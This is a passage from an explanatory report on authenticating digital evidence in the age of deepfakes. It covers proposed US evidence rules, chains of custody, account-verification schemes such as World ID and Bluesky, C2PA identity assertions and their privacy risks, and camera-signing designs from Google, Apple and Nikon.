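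Courts also have to deal with people who dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a problem known as the "liar's dividend". Judges have handled this inconsistently. Mitchell describes a trial in which the court let defence counsel question an agent about AI manipulation even though counsel had nothing to support the theory. In the Canadian case *R. v. Medow* (2025), the court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the council's new guidance is for judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence. The guidance is not binding, but *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

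The US committee's working draft of an amendment, Rule 901(c), would handle deepfake disputes in two steps. First, a party alleging AI fabrication would have to present enough evidence to support that finding. If it did, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. At present, a judge who thinks a video is probably fake should still let the jury see it if a reasonable jury could disagree. Under the draft's second step, the judge would exclude it. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at this step, because a good fake can fool the witness too.

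Custody would probably matter more under this draft than it does now. Brinsa reports that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed eight examples of facts that could support an allegation of fabrication. At most two of these are things a person can see or hear in the item. The others include anomalous metadata, a missing original file and gaps in custody.

A case like *Amyda* could be harder to prosecute if a judge treated the missing original as sufficient evidence of fabrication, because the victim's testimony would then have to meet a higher standard. A missing original is weak evidence of fabrication on its own, since most people who receive a video get only a copy.

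The committee has not adopted the draft. It favoured a wait-and-see approach in 2025 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025), and in May 2026 it again decided against an amendment for now. One reason was a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Of 931 judges who responded, 15 (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. But these figures exclude fakes that nobody challenged and cases in state courts, which hear most family disputes.

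### Evidence that a party admits AI produced

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington state judge excluded a video that both sides knew AI had altered. Joshua Puloka, charged with killing three people outside a bar, wanted to show the jury a phone video that his expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The prosecution's expert found that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the source. Washington applies the *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept a scientific method, and the judge found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one.

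A better chain of custody would not have helped Puloka, because even with a complete log of the enhancement, the added pixels would still have been the software's predictions.

Duranti explains why courts treat machine output differently from human statements. An email contains a person's statement, so the court wants to know whether that person was truthful and accurate. For a cash machine's transaction log, which contains no human statement, the question is whether the program worked properly. A spreadsheet mixes the two, and so does a chatbot transcript, since a person writes the prompts and a model produces the replies.

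Lawyers disagree about whether the question of a program having worked is one of authenticity or reliability. Duranti places it under authenticity, and Rule 901(b)(9) likewise lets a party authenticate machine output by showing that the process gives accurate results. The committee's proposals treat it mainly as a question of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability, and cites a committee memo warning that repeal could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

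Another proposal, Rule 707, would close a gap in the reliability rules. If an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 already requires the judge to examine the expert's methods. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the AI output without an expert, for example through somebody who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. Under Rule 707, the party would have to show that the output:

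- will help the judge or jury decide the case
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The May 2026 version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the output, but would let a judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. If a party offered an AI detector's score as proof that the bridge video was fake, the detector would probably have to meet this standard too.

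The committee published its first version of proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, so the redraft refers to artificial intelligence instead. In May 2026 the committee chose to consult technical experts before putting the redraft out for comment. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, took no action in June and sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

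The committee heard from a panel on deepfakes in October. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told members she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking. For now, federal courts decide these disputes under the existing rules.

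### Starting custody when the camera records

Investigators can shorten the undocumented period before collection by starting the chain of custody at the moment of recording. In 2015, the International Bar Association launched the eyeWitness to Atrocities app for this purpose. People who document possible war crimes record inside the app, which notes the time, the location and nearby phone masts and wireless networks, and computes a hash. They then send the encrypted file to a secure server, where the eyeWitness organisation keeps the master copy and controls access.

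In 2018 a military court in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity over attacks on villages in 2012. The evidence included photographs of mass graves and survivors' injuries that investigators had taken with the app. The app's records supported the capture and integrity claims by tying each picture to a time and place and showing that nobody had changed it since. But the investigators took the pictures years after the attacks, so the prosecution needed other evidence of who was responsible.

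The app can't detect staged scenes, and a court still has to trust the organisation that runs the server. That organisation is the neutral custodian Duranti describes, with no reason to alter the records or let others alter them.

### What an online reader lacks

Courts can accept a low threshold for admitting evidence because the other side can challenge the evidence afterwards. Its lawyers can cross-examine witnesses, hire an expert and ask for the original device, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Somebody who sees the bridge video in a feed has none of these safeguards, though technical schemes can supply some of them.

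| What a court has | Technical substitute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who says the copy matches the source | A hash or signature check | Very little, if the reader can trust the original hash or key |
| A witness who says when and where somebody made the recording | Signed time and location data from the device | Proof that the device received honest data |
| A witness who explains what the recording shows | None | Knowledge of the event |
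| An opponent who tests the evidence | None | Somebody with a reason to look for flaws and the power to demand files |
| Penalties for lying | Revoking a certificate or suspending an account | A known person who has something to lose |

The witness who testifies that a copy is accurate is the easiest to replace, because Rule 902(14) already accepts a written certification in place of live testimony and anyone can compare hashes with software. But Duranti points out that authentication establishes a record's authenticity only at one moment. The digital certificate behind a C2PA signature, for example, may have expired by the time a reader checks it, so a custodian should record when they checked the signature and what they found.

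No technical scheme replaces an opposing party who can challenge the evidence. Fact-checkers and hostile commenters can challenge a video too, but they can't make the resident hand over the phone. They can also call a genuine video fake with little consequence, whereas a judge can restrain a lawyer who does so. Furman's report cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a court reversed a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had claimed, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". However, Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist quoted by Thomson Reuters, worries that too many warnings about deepfakes will make jurors doubt legitimate evidence.

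Penalties depend on knowing who is responsible. The judge in *Mendones* could dismiss the case because the people who submitted the video were in front of her. After an authority revokes a camera's certificate, the person who misused the camera can buy another or open a new account unless somebody can identify them.

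## Verifying the account that publishes

Account-level schemes tie an account to something harder to replace than a username, such as a passport, a web domain or a human body. The schemes differ in what the account holder submits, who checks it and what a successful check shows.

| Scheme | What the account holder submits | Who checks | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid badge (X) | A subscription payment | The platform | Somebody paid |
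| Document check (Meta Verified) | Government ID and a payment | The platform | The profile matched an identity document |
| Domain handle (Bluesky) | A code placed on a web domain | Software | Whoever runs the account controlled the domain |
| Designated verifier (Bluesky) | Whatever the verifier asks for | An organisation that Bluesky has chosen | That organisation vouches for the account |
| Personhood credential | A cryptographic proof | An issuer at enrolment, then the platform | One unnamed person enrolled with the issuer |
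| World ID (with an Orb scan) | Pictures of face and irises, then a proof | A scanning device, then the platform | One unnamed person enrolled, and the irises were new to the system |

### Badges, documents and domain names

Until 2022, Twitter gave a free blue checkmark to well-known accounts after its staff had confirmed who ran them. After Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, it began selling the same mark to subscribers. Within days, someone posing as the drug company Eli Lilly bought a checkmark and announced that insulin was free, and the real company apologised.

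Charging for accounts makes it more expensive to run thousands of them. But *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that fees fall hardest on poorer users and do little to stop the most profitable fraud.

Meta asks for government ID from individual subscribers to Meta Verified, its subscription for Facebook and Instagram, and compares the ID with the profile. This supports the claim that the account belongs to the person it names, but such checks are getting easier to get past. According to Adler and colleagues, AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Passports with a readable chip are harder to fake because the chip holds data that the issuing state has signed.

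The social network Bluesky lets people use a web domain as their account name without submitting an identity document. The account holder puts the account's permanent identifier in the domain's settings or in a file on the website. Bluesky's software looks for the identifier there and, if it matches, shows the domain as the account name.

How reliably a handle identifies who runs an account depends on its domain. A handle that ends in a newspaper's familiar web address is good evidence that the newspaper runs the account, and a handle on a restricted government domain is even stronger evidence. But a stranger who registered a lookalike domain yesterday can pass the same check.

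Since April 2025, Bluesky has also let chosen organisations, such as the *New York Times*, verify accounts, including those of their own journalists. Readers can tap the checkmark to see who issued it. A newspaper knows its staff better than a platform does, so of these badges, this one is probably the strongest evidence of a journalist's identity, as long as the newspaper withdraws it when the journalist leaves.

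### The European Commission's decision on X's checkmark

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that about €45 million of this was for the blue checkmark. The rest was for poor advertising transparency and for restricting researchers' access to public data.

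The Commission relied on Article 25 of the DSA, which bans deceptive design. In a press release quoted by PPC Land, it objected that anyone could buy "verified" status "without the company meaningfully verifying who is behind the account". It concluded that this exposed users to scams and impersonation and made it hard for them to judge whether accounts were authentic.

The DSA does not require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to mislead people about whether they have done so, as the Polish regulator UKE explains in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). By this reasoning, X could presumably sell a badge that plainly meant "subscriber".

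X and Musk are challenging the decision at the EU's General Court. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases filed on 16 February 2026 by X's companies, by X.AI Holdings and by Musk personally.

In September the United States applied to intervene on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses the Commission of exceeding its jurisdiction and of looking behind the corporate structure to reach Musk and unrelated companies. These arguments concern whom the Commission may regulate and fine, so the court could accept them without deciding whether the checkmark misled anyone. The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend its position in court, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

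### Proving "one person" without showing which person

To keep out large numbers of fake accounts, a platform needs to know that each account belongs to a different person, but it doesn't need anyone's name. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US regulator's consultation on internet rules, and a limit per person would have made this much harder.

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose personhood credentials for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to any website that they have one, without revealing which one. Suppose the resident who posted the bridge video wants to join a platform that requires a credential. In simplified form, the system works like this:

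1. **Enrolment.** The issuer checks that the resident is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example by using tax numbers. The resident's phone creates a private key k and keeps it secret. The issuer adds the matching public key to a list of valid keys.
2. **A code for this platform.** When the resident signs up, the phone computes n = H(k, s), where H is a hash function and s is the name of the platform. Cryptographers call n a nullifier.
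3. **The proof.** The phone sends n with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the platform that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is "I hold a private key that matches some public key on the list, and I computed n from that key and this platform's name."
4. **The check for duplicates.** The platform stores n. If the resident tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same n and the platform can refuse.

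On a different platform, s is different, so the resident gets an unrelated code and the two companies can't match their records. The issuer can't help them either, because computing n requires k and the issuer has only the public keys. If phones computed n from the public key instead, the issuer could work out everyone's codes and identify the people behind them.

The mathematics protects only the credential, so websites can still recognise people by their browser, email address or phone number. The limit of one account per person applies separately to each issuer, so if a platform accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open up to three accounts. Adler and colleagues prefer having several issuers to having a single one, which could shut people out completely. They note that around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based only on government ID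 would exclude many of them.

A personhood credential supports the personhood claim but not a claim about a named author. Someone could use their own valid credential to open an account in the council's name. The platform could then suspend the account and refuse that credential in future, which is a much stronger penalty than banning an email address.

### World ID

World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, runs the best-known system of this kind. People look into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and irises. According to World's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the pictures into an iris code and checks that the person has not enrolled before. It then encrypts the images, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. Quartz reports that World has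 drawn 18 million sign-ups, which it encouraged with cryptocurrency payments, and scrutiny from regulators on three continents.

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that, besides the Orb, World offers sign-in options that use no biometrics. These presumably give weaker assurance that each person has only one account, so a reader would need to know which check somebody passed to interpret their World ID badge.

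In October 2026 World made its check available to all of Zoom's business customers, so that people in a video meeting can show they are not deepfakes. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, notes that the first partners include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm have bought World's WLD token, so their adoption is poor evidence that customers with no stake in the project want the check. Adler and colleagues had warned that tying a personhood system to a cryptocurrency complicates the issuer's incentives.

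### Verified accounts that AI runs

A person who passes any of these checks can then paste in text from a chatbot or hand the whole account to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then has an agent run a romance scam from it. They argue that the credential still helps, because it limits the scammer to one profile instead of hundreds. But the person who receives the messages is no better off, and may trust the profile more because of its badge.

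A platform can ban such delegation, but would have to detect it from behaviour, such as activity at all hours. This signal is weak because an agent can easily be active only during office hours.

Newer schemes openly allow delegation. In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person lend their World ID to an agent. The agent can then prove to a website that it acts for a unique human without revealing who that person is, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. World later let users connect their World ID to coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex, according to Unchained. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that by October World was also offering agent verification to banks.

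AgentKit shows how loosely "controls" is used in the personhood claim that a human controls the account. The human behind an agent has authorised it and can switch it off, but may not have read anything it posted. That authorisation is enough for a website that wants to limit each person to one free trial or one concert ticket. But AgentKit does not prove who is operating the account at a given moment, so someone in a discussion forum can't rely on it to know whether a person is replying to them.

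A badge that showed both facts, such as "one verified person, replies by an agent", would be more useful. The second fact would depend on honest disclosure, because a person can always run an agent through an account they have declared to be their own.

### Sold and hijacked accounts

Control of an account can change after the account has been checked. In January 2024, somebody got a phone company to move the number linked to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account to a new SIM card. They used the number to take over the account and announced that the agency had approved investment funds that hold bitcoin, which it did not do until the next day. The post came from the agency's real account even though the agency had not published it, so checking the account's original owner would not have exposed it.

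People also give up their accounts willingly. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. The estimate is too broad to establish much beyond the market's existence, and it mostly covers accounts without identity checks.

They expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open many accounts. People would verify accounts for a fee and pass the accounts to AI operators, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs (the picture puzzles that websites use to exclude bots). A limit of one credential per person should raise the price, because each seller would be giving up their only credential.

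Issuers can make credentials expire quickly or check the holder again. World can compare a new selfie with the picture from the Orb. However, a copy of its white paper on WorldDAO's website says this isn't completely reliable, because somebody may have tampered with the phone or its camera. Repeated checks are also a nuisance, and a willing seller can take the selfie whenever the buyer needs one.

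### Attaching an identity to the file

A profile badge also doesn't carry over when someone copies a post elsewhere. If somebody downloads the council's statement about the bridge and sends it to a group chat, the recipients see the statement but not the account that issued it.

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has written an extension to the C2PA standard that attaches the identity of a person or organisation to a file. The ordinary signature on a Content Credential is evidence of which tool made the record (LF Decentralized Trust, 2025). A CAWG identity assertion also lets a person or organisation prove that they control a digital identity and state their role in relation to the file, according to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

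A signed file, like a signed charter, carries the signer's name with it, which a profile badge doesn't do. The signer can also specify whether they made the file or only published it. Signing helps against hijacking too, because a thief who takes over a council's social media account can't sign files as the council without also getting its signing key. But the signer's name is lost if a platform strips the signature record on upload, and a valid signature doesn't show that the signer avoided AI.

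Adler and colleagues suggest that an assertion could carry a personhood credential instead of a name. This would show that some human had attached their one credential to the file, which is good evidence of human involvement but doesn't show how much of the work that person did.

The UK government began a trial of Content Credentials in October 2026. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, the government would sign some of its digital content over the following weeks. Journalists, fact-checkers and members of the public could then check who created an item, whether somebody had edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel.

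The trial could support the publication claim well, since the government is well placed to know what it has published. The government also promises that people can verify that nobody has altered content "in a misleading way", but a signature can reveal only that a file has changed, and a person has to judge whether the change is misleading. As long as the government signs only some of its content, a missing credential doesn't indicate that content is fake.

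People also need a reliable checking tool. The government recommends Adobe Inspect, the tool that missed Nikon's revocation of its camera's certificate. If a thief stole a government key, readers using a tool with this fault could keep trusting forgeries after the government revoked the key.

### The risk to sources

If a file carries its signer's identity, people the signer wants to hide from can also see it. In July 2026 the human rights group WITNESS, which trains people to document abuses on video, published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. It uses seven fictional scenarios to show how governments or companies could exploit provenance records. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of these scenarios at length.

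In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software with C2PA because her distributors require it. She gave her name and email address when she installed it, and by default the software uses the CAWG extension to attach them to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name.

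Removing the name is not always enough to protect a source's identity. In another scenario, a human rights organisation leaves its identity out of footage from a war zone but openly signs its work from safer places. Both sets of files carry the signature of the same unusual tool. A hostile government searches an index of published credentials, matches the tool and identifies the team using what it knows about where the organisation works.

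WITNESS also warns that checking a file can expose the reader. Some tools contact an outside server, which may record the reader's internet address, the time and the file checked.

The scenarios are fictional, so they can't show how often such exposure happens. But a bad default setting is enough to produce the filmmaker's case, without broken cryptography or unusual behaviour. In its own assessment of harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, C2PA accepts that states might abuse the system. WITNESS wants to keep provenance records. In its *Trustworthy by Design*, spokesman Jacobo Castellanos calls them "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asks for safeguards.

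C2PA's first reply, in *Due Diligence Actions*, is that the specifications are opt-in and include features to protect personal information. This is a good answer for a person who chooses a tool freely and understands its settings. It does not help the filmmaker, whose distributors made the choice, or a journalist in a country that requires signed identity for publishing. WITNESS points out that a government could impose such a rule without changing the standard.

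A second reply is that an editing tool can redact an assertion, such as a name or location, and note the removal in a new record, as C2PA's implementation guidance explains. A newspaper could do this before it publishes a source's video. But the World Privacy Forum found that some kinds of assertion can't be redacted, and C2PA warns that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases. Redaction also comes too late if the source has already sent the original to the wrong person.

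A third reply is to hide the signer's identity. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares four ways to do this. They differ in whether readers can tell that two files have the same signer, and whether the authority that issued the certificate can recognise it.

| Method | Can readers link the signer's files? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Works with the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
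| Pseudonymous certificate that the signer makes | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for each file | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signature, which reveals only chosen attributes | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Only in part |

A pseudonym suits an anonymous artist who wants credit for a body of work, but it would be dangerous for a whistleblower, because one slip would connect them to everything published under it. Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new certificate for each picture, so readers can't use the certificates to link pictures to each other, but a court order could still target the issuer.

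The last two methods are the most promising for sources. With either, a photographer could prove that they belong to a news agency's network without anyone, including the agency, being able to tell which member took the picture. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but existing checking tools can't read the results.

None of these methods would have fully protected the team in the war zone. They hide the signer's certificate, but the tool, place and time can still narrow down who signed. An anonymous signature protects the signer only if many other people could plausibly have made it, so a source would also need identifying details redacted.

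### When the publisher matters more than the use of AI

When a council posts that a bridge will stay closed until Friday, a driver wants to know whether the council really issued the notice. It hardly matters whether a press officer or a chatbot drafted it, because the council has to answer for it either way and can correct it if it is wrong. The same goes for a company's financial results or a hospital's opening hours, where the publisher has the authority to make the statement and something to lose if it is false.

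A label for AI use also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If about half of new English articles are mainly AI-generated, as Graphite estimates, excluding labeled articles would remove about half of the total without separating careful publishers from careless ones. C2PA (2025) similarly supports relying on the signer, arguing that a reader can trust a file because of who signed its latest record, even if part of the file's history is missing.

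Some deception involves no AI-generated content to label. Adler and colleagues describe a network of AI accounts that repost real people's messages to push a political agenda. Because humans wrote every message, only a check on the accounts could reveal that one person runs them all. They also imagine a man who lost his fluent speech and uses an AI copy of his own voice on the phone. An AI detector would correctly flag the voice, but the company he is calling needs to know whether he is a real customer.

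Knowing who published something helps less when a reader wants evidence of an event or an experience. A hotel review is useful because the reviewer stayed at the hotel, so a review of an invented stay is no better when a verified person had a chatbot write it than when a bot posted it. With the bridge video, viewers could learn from the resident's passport whom to blame for a fake, but not whether a camera recorded the collapse. A stranger's legal name adds very little for most viewers, since they have no record of the stranger's honesty and no practical way to hold that person to account.

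A newspaper can connect the two kinds of evidence. Its reporters can interview the resident, examine the original file on the phone and visit the bridge. If the resident needs protection, the newspaper can remove the identifying records and publish the video under its own signature. Readers then depend on how well the newspaper checked, which they can judge from its past work and willingness to publish corrections.

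## Verifying the device that records

A newspaper can examine the resident's phone, but most viewers can't. Device-level schemes give viewers some of the same evidence by having the camera sign a picture when it takes one. Google and Apple describe this for photographs, not video, so suppose the resident also took a photograph of the fallen bridge.

### From light to signature

The details differ between cameras, but a signed photograph usually goes through these steps:

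1. The lens focuses light onto the sensor, a grid of millions of tiny light meters. Each one sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour.
2. The sensor sends its measurements to the main processor over a connection inside the phone.
3. Software turns the measurements into a picture. It estimates the two missing colours at each point (demosaicing), brightens the corners that the lens left dark (lens-shading correction), adjusts the range of brightness to suit a screen (tone mapping) and compresses the result. Many phones also merge several exposures.
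4. Software adds details such as the time, and computes a hash.
5. A security chip signs the hash with a private key that it never releases. An attacker who takes over the phone's software can't copy the key, but may be able to make the chip sign something false.
6. A certificate links the matching public key to a genuine device from that maker.

The signature protects the picture only from step 5 onwards, so it matters a great deal how early a design signs.

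| Design | What it signs | What could go wrong beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon Z6 III | The picture that the camera's software produced | A camera function could let in outside image data |
| Google Pixel 10 | The JPEG file that the camera app produced | A faulty app or a hacked operating system could alter the picture |
| Apple Reference Image | Raw data inside the sensor, then the processed picture | Somebody could tamper with the sensor or fake the scene in front of it |

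In a technical post on Reference Image, Apple (2026) argues that signing a picture at the end of processing allows two attacks. An attacker can feed false pixel data into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and alter the picture before the phone signs it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke relays forensics researcher Neal Krawetz's warning that the first attack is straightforward for someone with a camera development kit.

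Signing the raw measurements closes both gaps, but raw measurements are not a viewable picture. Somebody has to process them after signing, and viewers have to trust that processing too.

Most makers sign late and follow the C2PA standard. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) lists Leica, Sony, Nikon and Google among them, and PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* adds Canon. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in 2025, use Content Credentials mainly to mark pictures that AI tools made or edited, which supports a claim about AI processing rather than about capture.

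### Google's Pixel 10

The Pixel 10, released in August 2025, attaches a Content Credential to every JPEG photograph from its built-in camera app. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) is Google's own account of the design.

The phone creates and stores its signing keys in a security chip called the Titan M2. Before Google's certification authority issues a certificate for a key, the phone has to pass attestation, in which its hardware vouches for the state of the device and its software. The authority checks that:

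- the request came from a genuine physical device
- the phone started up securely with a certified version of Android, and how recent its security patches are
- the genuine camera app asked for the key
- the security chip created the private key and holds it

With these checks, the camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest rating that C2PA's conformance programme then offered. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that any claim still depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and therefore on up-to-date patches. Someone who exploits an unknown flaw in Android might get a valid signature on any picture they choose. Attestation also can't catch a bug in the genuine app, because it identifies which program made the request but doesn't check whether that program works properly.

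The Pixel uses a new key and certificate for each picture, so outsiders can't use them to link a person's pictures. Lynch and Hanna say that Google can't either, since the phone doesn't need a user account to pass attestation. This claim depends partly on a policy of not logging internet addresses, which users have to trust.

Certificates expire, so a checker needs evidence that the phone signed the picture while its certificate was still valid. Cameras normally get this evidence from a time-stamping server. The Pixel 10 can also produce a signed time offline, using a secure clock separate from the one its owner can set. The secure clock synchronises when the phone is online and keeps running offline until the phone is switched off. The resident could therefore get a trustworthy time even if the collapse had cut off the local phone network. The location in a Pixel file is weaker evidence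 because people can edit it.

### Apple's Reference Image

Apple introduced Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. It works only with the main camera, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). The owner has to choose the camera's Reference mode before taking the picture. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* examined a test version of the software and found that the feature was off by default and that nobody could authenticate an ordinary photo later.

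Apple borrows its terms from film photography. The phone makes a "digital negative", which the owner can later "develop" into a viewable reference image.

**Making the negative.** The sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the pixel data immediately after capture. Its internal software can't modify the data. Each sensor creates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it, according to Gregory (2026) in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. Gregory works for WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. A separate security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and digital zoom.

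The negative also includes two limits on when the owner took the picture. About every 15 minutes on average, the phone fetches a signed time token from Apple. The latest token goes into the negative, and because nobody could have had that token before Apple issued it, the photograph must be more recent. After the capture the phone requests a second token, which shows that the photograph already existed. If Apple issued the tokens at t₁ and t₂, the capture time t satisfies

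t₁ < t < t₂.

Suppose the phone fetched a token at 2:05 pm, the resident took the photograph at 2:12 and the second token arrived at 2:13. The record then proves only that the photograph was taken between 2:05 and 2:13. TechSpot reports that an offline phone can add the second token later, so if the resident had no signal until the next morning, the range would extend until then.

If the owner chooses to develop a negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says it designed so that not even Apple can see the data. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone. They then demosaic, tone-map and compress the picture, and Apple's signing service signs the resulting JPEG. The signature combines a conventional algorithm (RSA-3072) with one that should withstand quantum computers (ML-DSA-87), so that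 people can still check the picture decades later.

Apple's Photos app can display the reference image beside the ordinary version, so viewers can spot an edit by comparing the two, without relying on a list of edits. For example, if the resident has erased a bystander from the ordinary version, the bystander still appears in the reference image.

Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so a stranger can't use signatures to tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. The negatives reveal more. According to 9to5Mac, an owner who shares a photograph with all its data may also send unique hardware identifiers and parts of the scene that they had cropped out. A source who needs anonymity should send only the developed image, but someone who expects a court case should also keep the negative, since it is the earliest record an examiner could ask for. Gregory says that after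 developing the image, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it.

Reference Image requires a lot of trust in Apple. In a passage quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), Apple says that experts can examine the software that develops the negatives. They can't examine the AI model that scores whether the raw data looks like the output of an Apple sensor, because Apple keeps its workings secret. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible, since publishing the model would help forgers get past it. Still, Apple can reject a picture based on a probability that outsiders can't check. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers also objected to the promise of anonymity depending on Apple's cloud.

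Apple (2026) said in a press release that Reference Image would not be available in China because of regulatory requirements. iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could not take reference images at launch, but people there could develop and view them.

### Stronger evidence or wider coverage

| | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| When it signs | After the app has processed the picture | In the sensor, and again after processing |
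| Which photographs | Every JPEG from the built-in camera app | Only those taken in Reference mode |
| Capture time | A single time from a clock in the phone | A range set by Apple's servers |
| How a viewer learns of edits | From the signed history, if it survives | By comparing two pictures |

Reference Image gives better evidence for the capture claim because a hacked operating system can't alter the pixels before the sensor signs them. Gregory calls it the most reliable approach to capture he has seen, although attackers have had only a few months to look for weaknesses.

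The Pixel's automatic signing is more useful for unexpected events, because a resident who sees a bridge start to fall is unlikely to change camera modes first. A reporter on assignment or someone photographing damage for an insurance claim has time to change modes. Since most people will never turn on Reference mode, the lack of a reference image is no reason to suspect a picture.

Apple also criticises C2PA systems for endangering photographers by tying pictures to a public identity, either a person's or a device's. This criticism is fair for a camera that signs everything with one key, but not for the Pixel 10, which never reuses a key. Apple's system is separate from C2PA, and PhotoWorkout warns of a "walled-off authentication silo". A picture desk that receives photographs from both phones has to understand two kinds of proof, and Apple's tools for displaying reference images in other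 apps run on Apple's own operating systems.

### The Nikon that signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon (2024) aimed to preserve "original, unaltered image data recorded using the camera" and planned to take tests with news agencies into account. A software update on 27 August 2025 added the signing service to its Z6 III camera, and Nikon (2025) presented this as a way to make images more credible.

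The service lasted about a week. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, according to a company email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later that month, it told users it would stop issuing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company also decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. It revoked them in November.

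Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* traces the fault that Adam Horshack found to the multiple-exposure function, which combines several frames into one picture. The camera signed a combined picture even though its sensor had not recorded all of it. Secure hardware did not prevent this, because the camera's own software gave it the wrong picture to sign.

Apple's design should prevent this failure, because the sensor signs its data before any other function can combine it with something else. The Pixel's attestation would not prevent it, because attestation checks that the device and software are genuine, and the Nikon's were. Google would have to rely on its camera app not having a similar flaw.

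Revocation also affected honest photographers, because a checker could no longer use the signature to tell their genuine pictures from forgeries. Trusted timestamps would not have helped. The fault had existed since the service began, so no signatures predated it.

Apple can revoke a single picture or all pictures from one sensor, which would limit the damage if someone hacked one phone. If every sensor had the same fault, Apple would face much the same choice as Nikon.

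### Photographs of screens

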